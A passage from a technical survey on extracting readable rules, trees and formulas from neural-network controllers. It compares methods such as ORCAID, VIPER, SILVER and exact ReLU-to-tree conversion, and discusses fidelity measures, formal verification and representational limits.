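Lopez-Miguel and colleagues conclude that ORCAID finds weaknesses more consistently than the other methods. This holds for most tasks when each method uses the surrogate size chosen for the main comparison. But when they also tried smaller surrogates and mirrored one rule at a time, Cubist found improvements in 83% of the double-pendulum experiments and ORCAID in 50%. Rules in a large set each cover a small region, so changing the network's behaviour in one region has little effect.

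An improvement shows that a different action would have been better, which is useful to someone who wants to retrain the network or override it in those states. It doesn't prove that the network failed to learn a symmetry, which is what Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suspect happened with the swimmer. A true reflection of the swimmer would reverse all its joint angles and both motor forces, but the mirrored rule reverses only one angle and keeps the formulas for the forces.

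### Readability scored by language models

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models, instead of people, to rate how understandable the surrogates were. Each model read a task description and the full text of two surrogates, scored both from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, and chose the better one. On seven of the nine tasks, all six models chose ORCAID's rules over CART's tree. On the hopper and the half-cheetah, the models were evenly split, and the trees had slightly higher average scores. All six models chose ORCAID's rules over Cubist's on every task except the hopper, where they were again evenly split.

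The scores depend heavily on which method ORCAID is compared with. On the half-cheetah, it averaged 2.6 next to CART and 3.5 next to Cubist. In the procedure that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe, ORCAID is always "Model A" and the other method is "Model B", so a preference for the first text could have helped ORCAID. Several questions also ask whether a surrogate has too many regions or parameters, so they largely repeat the measurement of size.

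A language model can read a tree of more than 200 lines in seconds, so its judgement may not reflect how hard a person would find the tree to understand. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe comparing its judgements with people's as important future work. A more direct test would be to give engineers the rules and ask them to predict what the controller will do in new states.

### A ship-docking controller

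Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, built a surrogate for a network that docks a simulated ship. The network takes nine inputs, such as the distance to the berth and the ship's speed. Its five outputs are the forces and angles of two rotating thrusters and the force of a third thruster that pushes sideways.

Gjærum and colleagues' surrogate is a model tree with a separate formula for each output in every leaf. Its 681 leaves are 5 to 15 levels deep. With nine inputs and a constant, each formula can contain ten numbers, so the formulas alone could hold about 34,000. They acknowledge that nobody could grasp the whole tree, although a person can follow the path to any one leaf.

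Getting a balanced set of queries was the most important and difficult part. Sampling began with random states. The tree then steered the ship, and further samples came from runs that ended in a collision. Over 1,000 test runs, the tree's average error was 7.6% to 9.3% of each output's range. When the tree steered, it hit an obstacle about 3% more often than the network did. Most of those extra collisions happened in runs where the tree and the network had followed similar paths, but their paths differed more when the network failed.

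When one tree predicts all five outputs, its total error combines errors in kilonewtons with errors in degrees. The angles span 180 degrees and the sideways force spans 100 kilonewtons, so a 10% error is 18 degrees for an angle and 10 kilonewtons for the force. After squaring, the angle error would count more than three times as much. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022), a companion paper, therefore puts all the outputs on a common scale. It prefers a single tree because building five takes much longer.

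Even scaled errors can be misleading when two outputs jointly determine one effect. A thruster that pushes with +50 kilonewtons at −90 degrees has the same effect as one that pushes with −50 kilonewtons at +90 degrees. Comparing the outputs separately would give errors of 100 kilonewtons and 180 degrees between two identical pushes. If the network used one setting in some states and the other in nearby states, a rule that averaged them would produce no push. Comparing the resulting forces on the ship would avoid both problems.

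Gjærum and colleagues let the network steer and use the tree to explain each action. They calculate each input's share by multiplying its value by its coefficient in the current formula, then dividing by the sum of the absolute values of all such products. If the formula were 2 × distance − 30 × speed, a distance of 30 and a speed of 1 would contribute 60 and −30, or shares of 67% and −33%.

Gjærum and colleagues point out that these shares ignore the conditions that led to the leaf. A leaf with a constant output would have no shares, although the conditions would explain the action completely. The explanations also changed quickly in the middle of the docking manoeuvre, as the ship's state moved from one leaf to another. Explaining each output separately is also a problem, because a thruster's force means little without its angle.

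### Fuzzy rules

The jumps between neighbouring formulas are a particular problem in control because they can make a motor jerk. Fuzzy rules avoid them by letting a condition hold partly. Suppose one rule sets a heater to 100% when the room is cold and another sets it to 0% when the room is warm. "Cold" could hold fully at 16 degrees and gradually weaken until it no longer holds at 20, while "warm" does the reverse. At 18 degrees both conditions hold with strength 0.5, so the heater runs at 50%.

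Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, consider fuzzy rules adequate for learning readable controllers from recorded data. But they warn that success often depends on knowing in advance which inputs matter, how many rules to use and what shape these transitions should have. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cite a 2019 method that approximates a trained controller with fuzzy rules, but it works only for discrete actions, so it provides no evidence about how closely fuzzy rules can approximate a controller with continuous actions.

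### Formulas found by genetic programming

Hein and colleagues instead look for a single short formula that covers all states. Genetic programming starts with a population of up to 1,000 random formulas and scores each one. Formulas with better scores are more likely to become parents, which exchange parts to produce new formulas. The program also adjusts the constants in the best formulas, simplifies expressions such as 2 + 3, and adds new random formulas to keep the population varied.

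To keep the formulas readable, Hein and colleagues measure each formula's complexity by adding up points for its parts. A variable, a constant, an addition, a subtraction or a multiplication counts as 1 point, a division as 2 and an "if" as 5. The formula 2 × position + velocity has a complexity of 5, from two variables, one constant and two operations. The program returns the best formula it has found at each level of complexity, so the user can decide whether a better score is worth a more complex formula.

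They compared two ways of scoring formulas. One measures how closely a formula imitates an existing network's actions, which is a form of pedagogical extraction. The other measures the return a formula achieves in a world model, a separate network trained on recorded data to predict how the system responds to each action. With the world model, the program can test thousands of bad controllers without risking a real turbine or other machine.

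On Mountain Car, cart-pole and a simulated industrial plant, the formulas scored by return did better than those that imitated a network. This agrees with the results for small trees trained directly on reward. However, the world model is only an approximation, and a formula may earn a high return by exploiting the model's errors. The formula must still be tested on the real system or a trusted simulator.

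## Testing whether an extracted controller behaves like the network

A surrogate controller can differ from the network in the actions it takes, the reward it collects and the states the system reaches. Five measures cover these differences.

| Measure | Definition | Question | States averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | Share of states in which both choose the same action | How often does the surrogate do what the network would do? | Usually the network's |
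| Action error | Average distance between the two actions | How far off are the surrogate's actions? | Usually the network's, sometimes with generated states added |
| Q-value lost | Q-value of the network's action minus that of the surrogate's | How much return does a mistake cost if the network takes over afterwards? | The surrogate's |
| Ratio of returns | Surrogate's return divided by the network's | Does the surrogate do the task as well? | Each controller's own |
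| Overlap of states | Share of time that both controllers spend in the same parts of the state space | Do they lead the system into the same situations? | Both, compared with each other |

A tester can compute action agreement and action error on any set of states, but the results depend on the states chosen. Craven's lift test used states from the network's runs, so it shows how often the tree would have disagreed while the network was in control. Measuring how often the two disagree once the tree is in control would require states from the tree's runs.

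In the formula behind VIPER, the Q-value lost equals the gap in return only when summed over the states the surrogate visits. Action error is a weaker guide to return, since Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that reducing it does not necessarily raise the return.

To calculate the overlap, we divide the state space into cells and find the share of time that each controller spends in each cell. The overlap is the sum of the smaller share from every cell. In the first section's example, one thermostat swings between 19 and 20 degrees and another between 20 and 21. Each spends half its time at 20, so the overlap is 50%, although their returns are equal.

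A high overlap does limit the gap in return. If the reward depends only on the cell, the average reward per step can differ by at most:

(1 − overlap) × (highest reward − lowest reward)

For the two thermostats, whose rewards are −1 and 0, the limit is 0.5 per minute. The actual difference is 0, which is why we can infer little about the overlap from equal returns.

### A close match that never settles

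Suppose the state is a single number x, which the controller should bring to zero. If u is the action, the system follows this rule:

next x = 1.2x + u

Without any control, x grows by 20% at every step. The network outputs u = −0.7x, so x halves at every step until it is practically zero.

Now replace the network with constant rules on the range from −1 to 1. Each rule covers a cell 0.2 wide, centred on a multiple of 0.2, and gives the network's action at the centre. This takes eleven rules, with the two outermost cells cut in half by the ends of the range. The three nearest to zero are:

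```
if x is between -0.3 and -0.1   then u =  0.14
if x is between -0.1 and  0.1   then u =  0
if x is between  0.1 and  0.3   then u = -0.14
```

If x is spread evenly over the range, the network's actions have a variance of 0.7² × 1/3, or about 0.163. The surrogate's action is off by 0.7 times the distance from x to the centre of its cell. That distance is at most 0.1, so the average squared error is 0.7² × 0.01/3, or about 0.0016. The R² of the actions is therefore 0.99.

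Starting from 0.75, the two controllers produce these values of x:

| Step | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 0.188 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.034 |
| 14 | 0.000 | 0.101 |
| 15 | 0.000 | −0.019 |

With the surrogate, x gets close to zero sooner than with the network, but it doesn't stay there. The surrogate outputs 0 in the centre cell, so x moves 20% further from zero each step until it leaves the cell. The neighbouring rule then pushes x back, in this case past zero, and x starts moving away again on the other side.

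The largest action error limits how far x can wander. Let e be the surrogate's action minus the network's. Under the surrogate:

next x = 1.2x − 0.7x + e = 0.5x + e

Since e is never larger than 0.07 in size, the next x is at most 0.5|x| + 0.07 in size. Applying this t times gives:

|x after t steps| ≤ 0.5ᵗ × |starting x| + 0.07 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)

The first term tends to zero and the series sums to 2, so x ends up within ±0.14. It actually stays within ±0.12, because that is the furthest x can get from inside the centre cell before the neighbouring rule acts.

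Halving the width of the cells would halve the band but not remove it. The band also depends on how strongly the network controls the system. A network that applied u = −0.25x would shrink x by only 5% per step. With the same cells, the action error would be at most 0.025, but the bound on x would be 0.025/0.05 = 0.5 because earlier errors would fade slowly.

If the reward at each step is −x², the network's return over steps 0 to 14 is −0.75 and the surrogate's is −0.73. In longer runs, the network's return stays at −0.75 while the surrogate's keeps falling, so someone who tested only short runs would wrongly conclude that the surrogate is slightly better.

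The R² of 0.99 also depends on which states it is computed over. Once x is moving back and forth near zero, the R² of the actions over the states the surrogate visits is only about 0.1, because the surrogate nearly always outputs 0 when the network would push x towards zero. The overlap could miss this difference too, because with cells 0.2 wide, both controllers spend more than 90% of their later steps in the centre cell. The cells must be narrower than the differences that matter.

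### SILVER: learning from states near a change of action

Published tests on games also show agreement and return coming apart. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extracted surrogates from networks that play two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner. They trained the networks with three common reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN (a form of Q-learning), PPO and A2C. SILVER is an earlier method for controllers with two actions, and their version works with more:

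1. Run the network for 1,000 games and compress each screen image into 16 numbers, called features.
2. Calculate a Shapley value for each feature in each state. This is the average change in the network's output when that feature becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known.
3. Group the states into clusters with similar Shapley values, using as many clusters as there are actions.
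4. For each pair of clusters, find the state whose Shapley values are most nearly the same distance from both centres.
5. Query the network for its action in each of these boundary states.
6. Fit a surrogate to the boundary states and their actions.

The original SILVER inferred a boundary state's action from the clusters around it, which is ambiguous when there are many clusters. Querying the network for the action instead, which Qian and colleagues call RL-guided labelling, removes that ambiguity.

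The surrogate still learns from very few states. Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions and so 36 pairs of clusters, and RoadRunner has 18 actions and 153 pairs. A state can also be equally far from two centres without being close to either, and a cluster need not correspond to one action. The boundary states may therefore be a poor sample of the places where the network changes its action.

Qian and colleagues fitted a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression as surrogates. The linear regression predicts the action's number and rounds it down. This treats action 6 as halfway between actions 5 and 7, although the numbering is arbitrary. The logistic regression has a separate linear formula for each action and chooses the action whose formula gives the highest value.

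*ReShap*, a follow-up by Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), drops the boundary states and fits the surrogates to every state the network visited. It also adds the lunar lander, a task with physical inputs such as speed and angle. The table combines results from both papers.

| Task | Network's training | Surrogate | Action agreement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man (2025) | PPO | Logistic regression | 82.9% | noticeably below the network's |
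| RoadRunner (2025) | DQN | Tree | 54.7% | slightly above the network's |
| Lunar lander (2026) | DQN | Tree | 78.0% | 45.6% of the network's |
| Lunar lander (2026) | DQN | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% of the network's |

In both papers, the surrogate with the higher agreement has the lower return. The comparison is cleaner for the two lunar lander surrogates because they imitate the same network. Their agreement differs by only 5 percentage points, so the difference in return must come mainly from which mistakes they make and the consequences of those mistakes.

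The 198.4% probably has more to do with the network than with the surrogate. *ReShap* describes this network as one of the weaker ones, and dividing by a small return exaggerates any difference. The linear regression scored −1,471% on the same network. In any case, a surrogate that earns twice the network's return is not behaving like the network.

*ReShap* treats return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary check, which suits a surrogate that will replace the network. The RoadRunner tree is a poor explanation of the network, though, because it would predict a different action from the network's almost half the time.

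Agreement also needs a baseline. In *ReShap*, the A2C network for Ms. Pac-Man chose one action in all 173,506 recorded states, and the network for RoadRunner chose one action in all 278,159 of its states. A tree with a single leaf matches either network perfectly on these states, so, as *ReShap* acknowledges, the results carry no information.

The definition of agreement in the 2025 paper does not specify whether the network or the surrogate was controlling the system when the states were collected. The linear example shows that the score could be very different in the two cases.

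### What the participants predicted

Qian and colleagues also tested one of their surrogates on 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. The surrogate was a tree extracted from the PPO network for Ms. Pac-Man, and it had scored slightly higher than the network. Each participant saw the tree and four game states, and worked out which action the tree would choose in each state. The researchers recorded the answers and the time taken, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

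An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action, so the test measures whether people can follow a tree. In one worked example, that means comparing three numbers with three limits. If a tree agreed with its network in 60% of states, a participant who followed the tree perfectly would predict the network's action correctly only 60% of the time.

Following the tree also doesn't require understanding the game. Its conditions have the form "feature 12 is at most 14,173", and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning. They still conclude that their approach substantially improves human understanding of the agent's behaviour, which this test can't establish.

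*ReShap* reports a similar study with 50 participants. The study's four questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, the features used in the 2025 tree's worked example. *ReShap*'s own tree begins by comparing feature 13 with a limit of 0.81. The participants therefore probably read the older tree, in which case their answers are not evidence about the newer method.

*ReShap* also reports scores for its full trees but prints versions that stop at three levels to keep them legible. A fair test of readability and fidelity has to use the same surrogate for both. A test of whether people can predict the network itself would also need a comparison group that hasn't seen the rules.

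### What a program can prove about a tree

Test runs cover only the starting states that someone tried, while a proof can cover infinitely many. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees with VIPER mainly for this reason. Their clearest example is the simplified Pong game, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth side. The state consists of five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity, and one for the paddle's position.

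Because the ball moves in straight lines and the tree gives one fixed action in each region, the state space divides into pieces, and within each piece the next state is a linear function of the current one. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never misses the ball. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies from the new position.

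Researchers tested whether an extracted tree could lose a game from any of the permitted starts. They wrote the game, the tree and the claim that the tree loses from at least one permitted start as a set of linear conditions joined by "and" and "or". They gave these conditions to Z3, a program that either finds values satisfying all of them or proves that none exist. If none exist, the tree can never lose from any of those starts.

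Z3 found a starting state from which the tree can lose. When the ball begins near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Testing had not revealed the problem, since the tree had a perfect return over 50 runs. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs, which were to add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where it went wrong, or to make the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

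The original network, whose return had also been perfect, did not lose from this start. This is another case where controllers with equal returns behave differently. Bastani and colleagues point out that the network might lose from other starts, which they could not rule out.

For cart-pole, the Z3 solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that a tree with two rules keeps the pole up. The proof covers only the first 10 steps of a 200-step run, assumes the pole starts close to upright, and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Such a proof depends on how accurately the system is modeled, and the researchers could not attempt one for Atari Pong because they had no equations for the game.

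They also tried to prove that the cart-pole controller is stable, meaning that the system settles at the target from any nearby start. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, although the tree had a perfect return. The reward requires only that the pole stays up, so a controller can get the full reward while the pole keeps swaying, much like x in the linear example.

The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves toward the target. For the linear system, x² is a Lyapunov function under the network's control, because each step multiplies it by 0.25. It is not one under the constant rules, because they move x from 0.05 to 0.06, which increases x².

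Bastani and colleagues obtained a stable tree by extracting it from a different controller, one calculated from the equations of motion by a standard engineering method. The new tree has a linear formula in each leaf. They proved, for a close approximation of the physics, that the system settles whenever it starts within 0.03 of the target on each of the four inputs.

For Atari Pong, researchers measured how far the state can move before the tree changes its action. This is easy to calculate for a tree because it is the distance to the nearest box with a different action. The calculation took under 2.9 seconds for each of five randomly chosen states, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. For a network that reads the same seven measurements, the solver Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and reached the one-hour time limit on the fifth. The comparison shows how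 much easier trees are to analyse, but a large distance doesn't mean that the action is right, since a controller that always moves the paddle up never changes its action.

### Carrying a proof over to the network

A proof about the tree applies to the controller in use if the tree replaces the network, as Bastani and colleagues intend. If the network stays in control, the proof does not apply to it unless someone also bounds the difference between the tree's and the network's outputs over the whole region the proof covers.

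In the linear system, such a limit extends the surrogate's safety proof to the network. From any x between −1 and 1, the constant rules bring the next x within ±0.52, leaving a margin of 0.48. Changing the action changes the next x by the same amount, so any controller whose action always stays within 0.48 of the surrogate's will keep x between −1 and 1 forever. The network's action is never more than 0.07 from the surrogate's, so the network will also keep x in this range.

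A small average difference doesn't show that the extracted controller behaves like the network. Suppose the network outputs −0.7x everywhere except between 0.500 and 0.501, where it outputs 2. A state in that gap leads to an x of about 2.6, far outside the range. Comparing the two controllers on 1,000 random states between −1 and 1 has a 61% chance of missing the gap entirely. The conformal intervals described earlier have the same limitation.

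For a small network, a solver can find the largest difference exactly. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum s if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Within a given box, let L and U be a lower and an upper limit on s, with L below zero and U above it. If a is a variable that must be 0 or 1, these conditions force h to equal the unit's output:

```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ s
h ≤ U × a
h ≤ s - L × (1 - a)
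```

The second and fourth conditions give h = s when a = 1, and the first and third give h = 0 when a = 0. Everything else in the network is a weighted sum, and so is the output of a constant or linear rule. The solver can therefore search each rule's box for the largest values of f(x) − g(x) and g(x) − f(x), where f is the network and g is the surrogate. The largest result over all the boxes is an upper limit on the difference between f and g for every input.

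In the linear example, two ReLU units are enough to represent the network:

f(x) = 0.7 × max(0, −x) − 0.7 × max(0, x)

In the cell from 0.1 to 0.3, one unit is always off and the other always on, so f(x) is −0.7x. The surrogate outputs −0.14 throughout the cell, so the two differ most at the ends, by 0.07. In the centre cell, either unit can be on, so the solver has to check both cases, and the largest difference is again 0.07.

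If n units can switch within a box, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. A solver can rule out many of them without checking each one, but the worst case still grows exponentially with n. Smaller boxes help because fewer units can switch inside them.

Checking the difference between the network and the tree can still be easier than proving the whole claim about the network directly, because a solver needs only one copy of the network to bound that difference. To follow the network through 40 steps of Pong, it would need 40 linked copies, each with its own switches.

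When the controller chooses among a few actions, the solver can search each leaf's box for a state where the network selects a different action from the tree. If no box contains such a state, the tree and the network select the same actions throughout the region, and every proof about the tree there also holds for the network. If some boxes contain one, the proof has to show that both actions are safe in those boxes.

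Bastani and colleagues don't calculate such limits for their trees. In Atari Pong, the network reads screen images while the tree reads seven measurements, so someone would have to describe mathematically which images can go with which measurements before even a faster solver could calculate the limits.

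## What a short list of rules cannot represent

Part of the difference between a surrogate and its network comes from badly chosen queries or splits, and a better method can reduce it. The rest comes from the form of the rules, and no method can remove it without changing that form. For example, there may be no set of twenty rules with constant outputs that closely matches a given network.

### How many boxes a sum needs

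Suppose a network adds up d inputs, which are independent of each other and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone cuts the input space into N boxes that don't overlap and gives each box a constant. However well they choose the boxes and the constants:

R² ≤ 1 − N^(−2/d)

The proof has four steps.

1. With the best constant, the squared error in a box is the variance of the outputs there. An input spread evenly over a side of length l has a variance of l²/12. Because the inputs are independent, their variances add up, and the error in the box is (l₁² + … + l_d²)/12.
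2. Among boxes of the same volume v, a cube has the smallest error, because the average of several positive numbers is never below their geometric mean. The sides of the cube are v^(1/d) long, so the error in any box of volume v is at least (d/12) × v^(2/d).
3. A box of volume v receives a share v of the inputs. The error over all boxes is therefore at least d/12 times the sum of v^(1 + 2/d). The volumes add up to 1 and the power is greater than 1, so this sum is smallest when every box has volume 1/N. It is then N^(−2/d).
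4. The variance of the output over the whole space is d/12. Dividing the error by this variance gives 1 − R² ≥ N^(−2/d).

Cutting each of five inputs into ten equal parts gives 100,000 boxes and an R² of 0.99, and no smaller number of boxes can do as well.

| Inputs | Fewest boxes for R² of 0.90 | Fewest boxes for R² of 0.99 | Highest R² with 20 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 0.95 |
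| 5 | 317 | 100,000 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 0.45 |

Other forms of rule avoid the problem. An oblique split can test the sum of the five inputs directly, and cutting that sum into 23 slices of equal width, each with its own constant, gives an R² of about 0.99. A single linear rule represents the sum exactly. When the contributions of rules are added together, as in RuleFit, ten one-condition rules for each input, 50 in all, reach the same R² of about 0.99 as 100,000 boxes.

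The bound assumes that the boxes don't overlap, which is true of every tree with ordinary splits and of a grid. In an ordered list, the final "otherwise" can cover a region that isn't a box. With two inputs, a list with one box and an "otherwise" can reach an R² of 0.54, above the limit of 0.50 for two separate boxes.

The bound is also much weaker when some inputs matter more than others, because boxes can be long in the directions that matter little. If one of the five inputs counts ten times as much as each of the others, the same proof gives a minimum of 507 boxes instead of 100,000. This helps explain why some of the trees in earlier sections did so well. On the energy-efficiency data, CART reached an R² of 0.99 with 40 leaves and eight inputs. If the eight inputs had been independent and equally important, 40 boxes could not have exceeded an R² of 0.60.

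Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, prove a related result for functions that add up a separate curve for each input. It requires only that each of s inputs has a noticeable effect over some part of its range. The error from using constants then falls no faster than N^(−2/s). (One lemma has a factor of 1/6 where its own steps give 1/12, which affects the constants in their bounds but not this rate.)

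They study trees that learn from noisy data, and show that the slow rate applies even if someone who knows the true function chooses the boxes. The rate is slow because each leaf's prediction averages only the examples in that leaf, without using examples from other leaves to estimate the overall trend, and not because CART chooses splits greedily. In their simulations with ten relevant inputs, the errors of CART trees fell at nearly the predicted rate, at which ten times as much data removes only about a third of the error. With twenty relevant inputs, it removes about a fifth.

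With yes/no inputs, a finite number of boxes can represent a network exactly, but that number may be large. If a network counts how many of ten switches are on, each box must fix all ten switches, because changing any one changes the output, so the list needs 1,024 boxes. TREPAN's m-of-n tests could express the same function with eleven rules, one for each possible count.

### Exact rules for ReLU networks

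Many networks can be rewritten exactly as rules if the rules can use linear formulas and oblique conditions. As with REFANN's line segments, a ReLU network's output is a single linear formula of the inputs throughout any region where the same units stay on. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network equals some tree with oblique splits and a linear formula in each leaf. It also describes finding and storing all the regions as a challenge.

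Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, build such trees for controllers that choose among a few actions:

1. Start with the whole input space as one region.
2. Look for a unit that can be both on and off within the region. If there is one, split the region where the unit switches.
3. Repeat this in each part until every unit is either always on or always off there.
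4. Compare the formulas for the actions, and split again wherever a different action becomes the best.

Their smallest example has one hidden unit, which outputs max(0, x). The scores of three actions are 0.001, 0 and the unit's output, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. The first split is at x = 0, where the unit switches on, and the second is at x = 0.001, where the third action overtakes the first:

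```
if x is at most 0                  then action 1
if x is between 0 and 0.001        then action 1
otherwise                          action 3
```

The first two rules give the same action, so they could be merged. The algorithm separates them because a unit switches between them. An exact list can therefore be longer than it needs to be to describe the behaviour.

The length, though, comes mainly from the number of regions. With two inputs, each hidden unit in the first layer switches along a straight line. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) counts the regions by adding one line at a time. A new line crosses each of the m existing lines at most once, so they cut it into at most m + 1 pieces. Each piece divides one region in two, so the new line adds at most m + 1 regions. Starting from one region, the maximum totals are 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on.

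For one hidden layer with n units and d inputs, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives the general limit:

number of regions ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. With 64 units and two inputs, the limit is 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081. With five inputs, it is 8,303,633.

According to *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), a network with one hidden layer and randomly drawn weights also has exactly this maximum number of regions. A linear formula with five inputs contains six numbers, so the 8.3 million formulas contain about 50 million numbers, not counting their conditions, while the network has only 449 weights and constants.

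Not all of these regions would matter to a reader. The count covers the entire input space, and many regions may lie far from any real input. Neighbouring regions can also share a formula. The network in the previous section that output −0.7x has two units, but one linear rule describes it.

The largest possible number of regions in a deep network grows exponentially with the number of layers. Random deep networks have far fewer regions, and their average number has an upper limit that depends on the total number of units and the number of inputs, but not on the number of layers.

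In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) studied networks with 32 to 192 hidden units, trained to control the half-cheetah, the swimmer and two other simulated robots. They followed each controller's path through the state space and counted how often it crossed from one linear region into another. The number of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of units. Training increased the number of crossings along the final path by only about 50%, and the regions there were about as dense as on paths made by random actions. The researchers had expected training to produce many small regions along the path, where fine control is useful.

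A controller might therefore use only a small share of its regions in normal operation, and Cohan and colleagues suggest extracting rules only from the regions it visits. Such a list would be exact on the recorded path but would not cover states elsewhere, which is a serious gap if the rules are to replace the controller.

Lal and Mithal tried a similar reduction on binary classifiers with only nine hidden units, in layers of six and three. They extracted exact rules for the positive class, then deleted every rule that applied to no training example. The last two columns give the fidelity of the shortened lists on test examples.

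| Data set | Rules in exact list | Rules after deletion | Fidelity (%) | Fidelity where the network is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2 | 98.2 |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9 | 93.3 |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5 | 53.1 |
| Car quality | 182 | 163 | 94.5 | 53.8 |

For adult income, the exact list is about seven times as long as a list of every distinct positive example in the training data. Part of the length comes from the algorithm, which always tests the inputs in the same order and so splits some rules into several narrower ones, but none of the lists is short even after the deletion.

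On the nursery and car data, the shortened lists keep most of the original rules but lose nearly half of their agreement with the network on the examples it gets wrong. The networks are at least 96% accurate on these two tasks, so the last column is based on few examples.

Exact methods now cover more kinds of network. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) turns networks with numerical outputs into oblique trees. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) writes a network as a list of regions and measures how the list grows with the network's size. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends exact trees to convolutional networks, which process images, and to recurrent networks, which have a memory. It replaces smooth activation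 functions, such as tanh, with line segments, so the trees for networks that use them are approximate.

Monke and colleagues concede that their exact trees are "possibly too complex to understand". They use the trees to calculate how much each input contributes to the output and offer those numbers as the explanation, so nobody has to read the trees themselves.

### Jumps between rules

A ReLU network's output changes continuously, while the output of a short rule list usually jumps at the borders between rules. The two linear ice-cream rules predicted 15 and 29 at their border of 20 degrees. Because these predictions are 14 apart, at least one rule must differ from the network's output by 7 or more just beside the border.

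The number of constant rules also limits how accurate they can be, whatever the shape of their regions. If a continuous output ranges from 0 to 100 and every prediction must be within 1 of it, each constant can cover only a band of outputs 2 units wide. This requires at least 50 rules, even with only one input and ideal splits.

Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studies the opposite problem of how well a network can imitate boxes. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of unlimited width, but a limit on the overall size of its weights, cannot output exactly 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. It can represent a smoothed version of the box, but with one standard kind of smoothing, the overall weight size required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Kumar separates this task from classification, where the output only has to fall on the correct side of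 a threshold. The jump at the border is therefore a problem mainly when the output's exact value matters.

The exact rules for a ReLU network give predictions without jumps, because neighbouring formulas agree where their regions meet. A short list can also avoid jumps if the fitting procedure forces its formulas to agree at the boundaries, but this leaves fewer ways to match the network inside each region. Fuzzy rules and M5's smoothing blend neighbouring formulas instead, so the reader has to combine several rules to work out one prediction.

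### Controllers that act at random

Some controllers use a network that outputs a probability for each action, then pick an action at random according to those probabilities. Extraction methods usually keep only the most likely action, so a controller that goes left 51% of the time becomes a rule that always goes left.

Always picking the same action instead of choosing between two at random does little harm if both are equally good, but it can ruin a strategy that depends on chance. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random a third of the time can't be beaten on average, but a rule that always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who notices. Chance also helps a controller that can't tell two situations apart. Suppose a robot sees the same grey wall in two corridors, one with its exit to the left and the other with its exit to the right. If it always goes left,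 it never gets out of the second corridor, but if it chooses a direction at random at each step, it eventually gets out of either one.

Action agreement is a misleading measure for stochastic controllers. If a network chooses one action with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, a fixed rule can match it at most 60% of the time. Two independent draws from the network agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). It is better to compare the probabilities that the rules and the network assign to each action.

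A list that allows only one action per rule cannot represent random choices. Giving each rule a probability for every action, such as "left 50%, right 50%", removes this limit and adds only a few numbers to each leaf. A surrogate can learn these probabilities as numerical outputs.

### Controllers with a memory

An ordinary rule depends only on the current input. Suppose a pump switches on when a tank is less than 20% full and stays on until the tank is 80% full. At 50%, the pump may be on or off, depending on which limit the water reached last. A list of rules based only on the current level, however long, will be wrong in one of these cases.

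Two rules suffice if they can refer to a stored state:

```
if the state is "resting" and the level is below 20%   then switch to "filling" and start the pump
if the state is "filling" and the level is above 80%   then switch to "resting" and stop the pump
```

A finite-state machine is a set of states with rules for moving between them. A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of continuous numbers, so extracting a state machine from it requires finding a small set of states in those numbers. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2019) add components to a trained network to reduce its memory and inputs to a limited number of discrete values, then read off a state machine. For a network that played Pong perfectly, three memory states and ten kinds of input were enough.

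Reducing a finite-state machine to the fewest possible states can make it harder to understand, because Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that this can merge states that mean different things. They instead simplify the larger machine in ways that preserve the points where the controller makes its main decisions.

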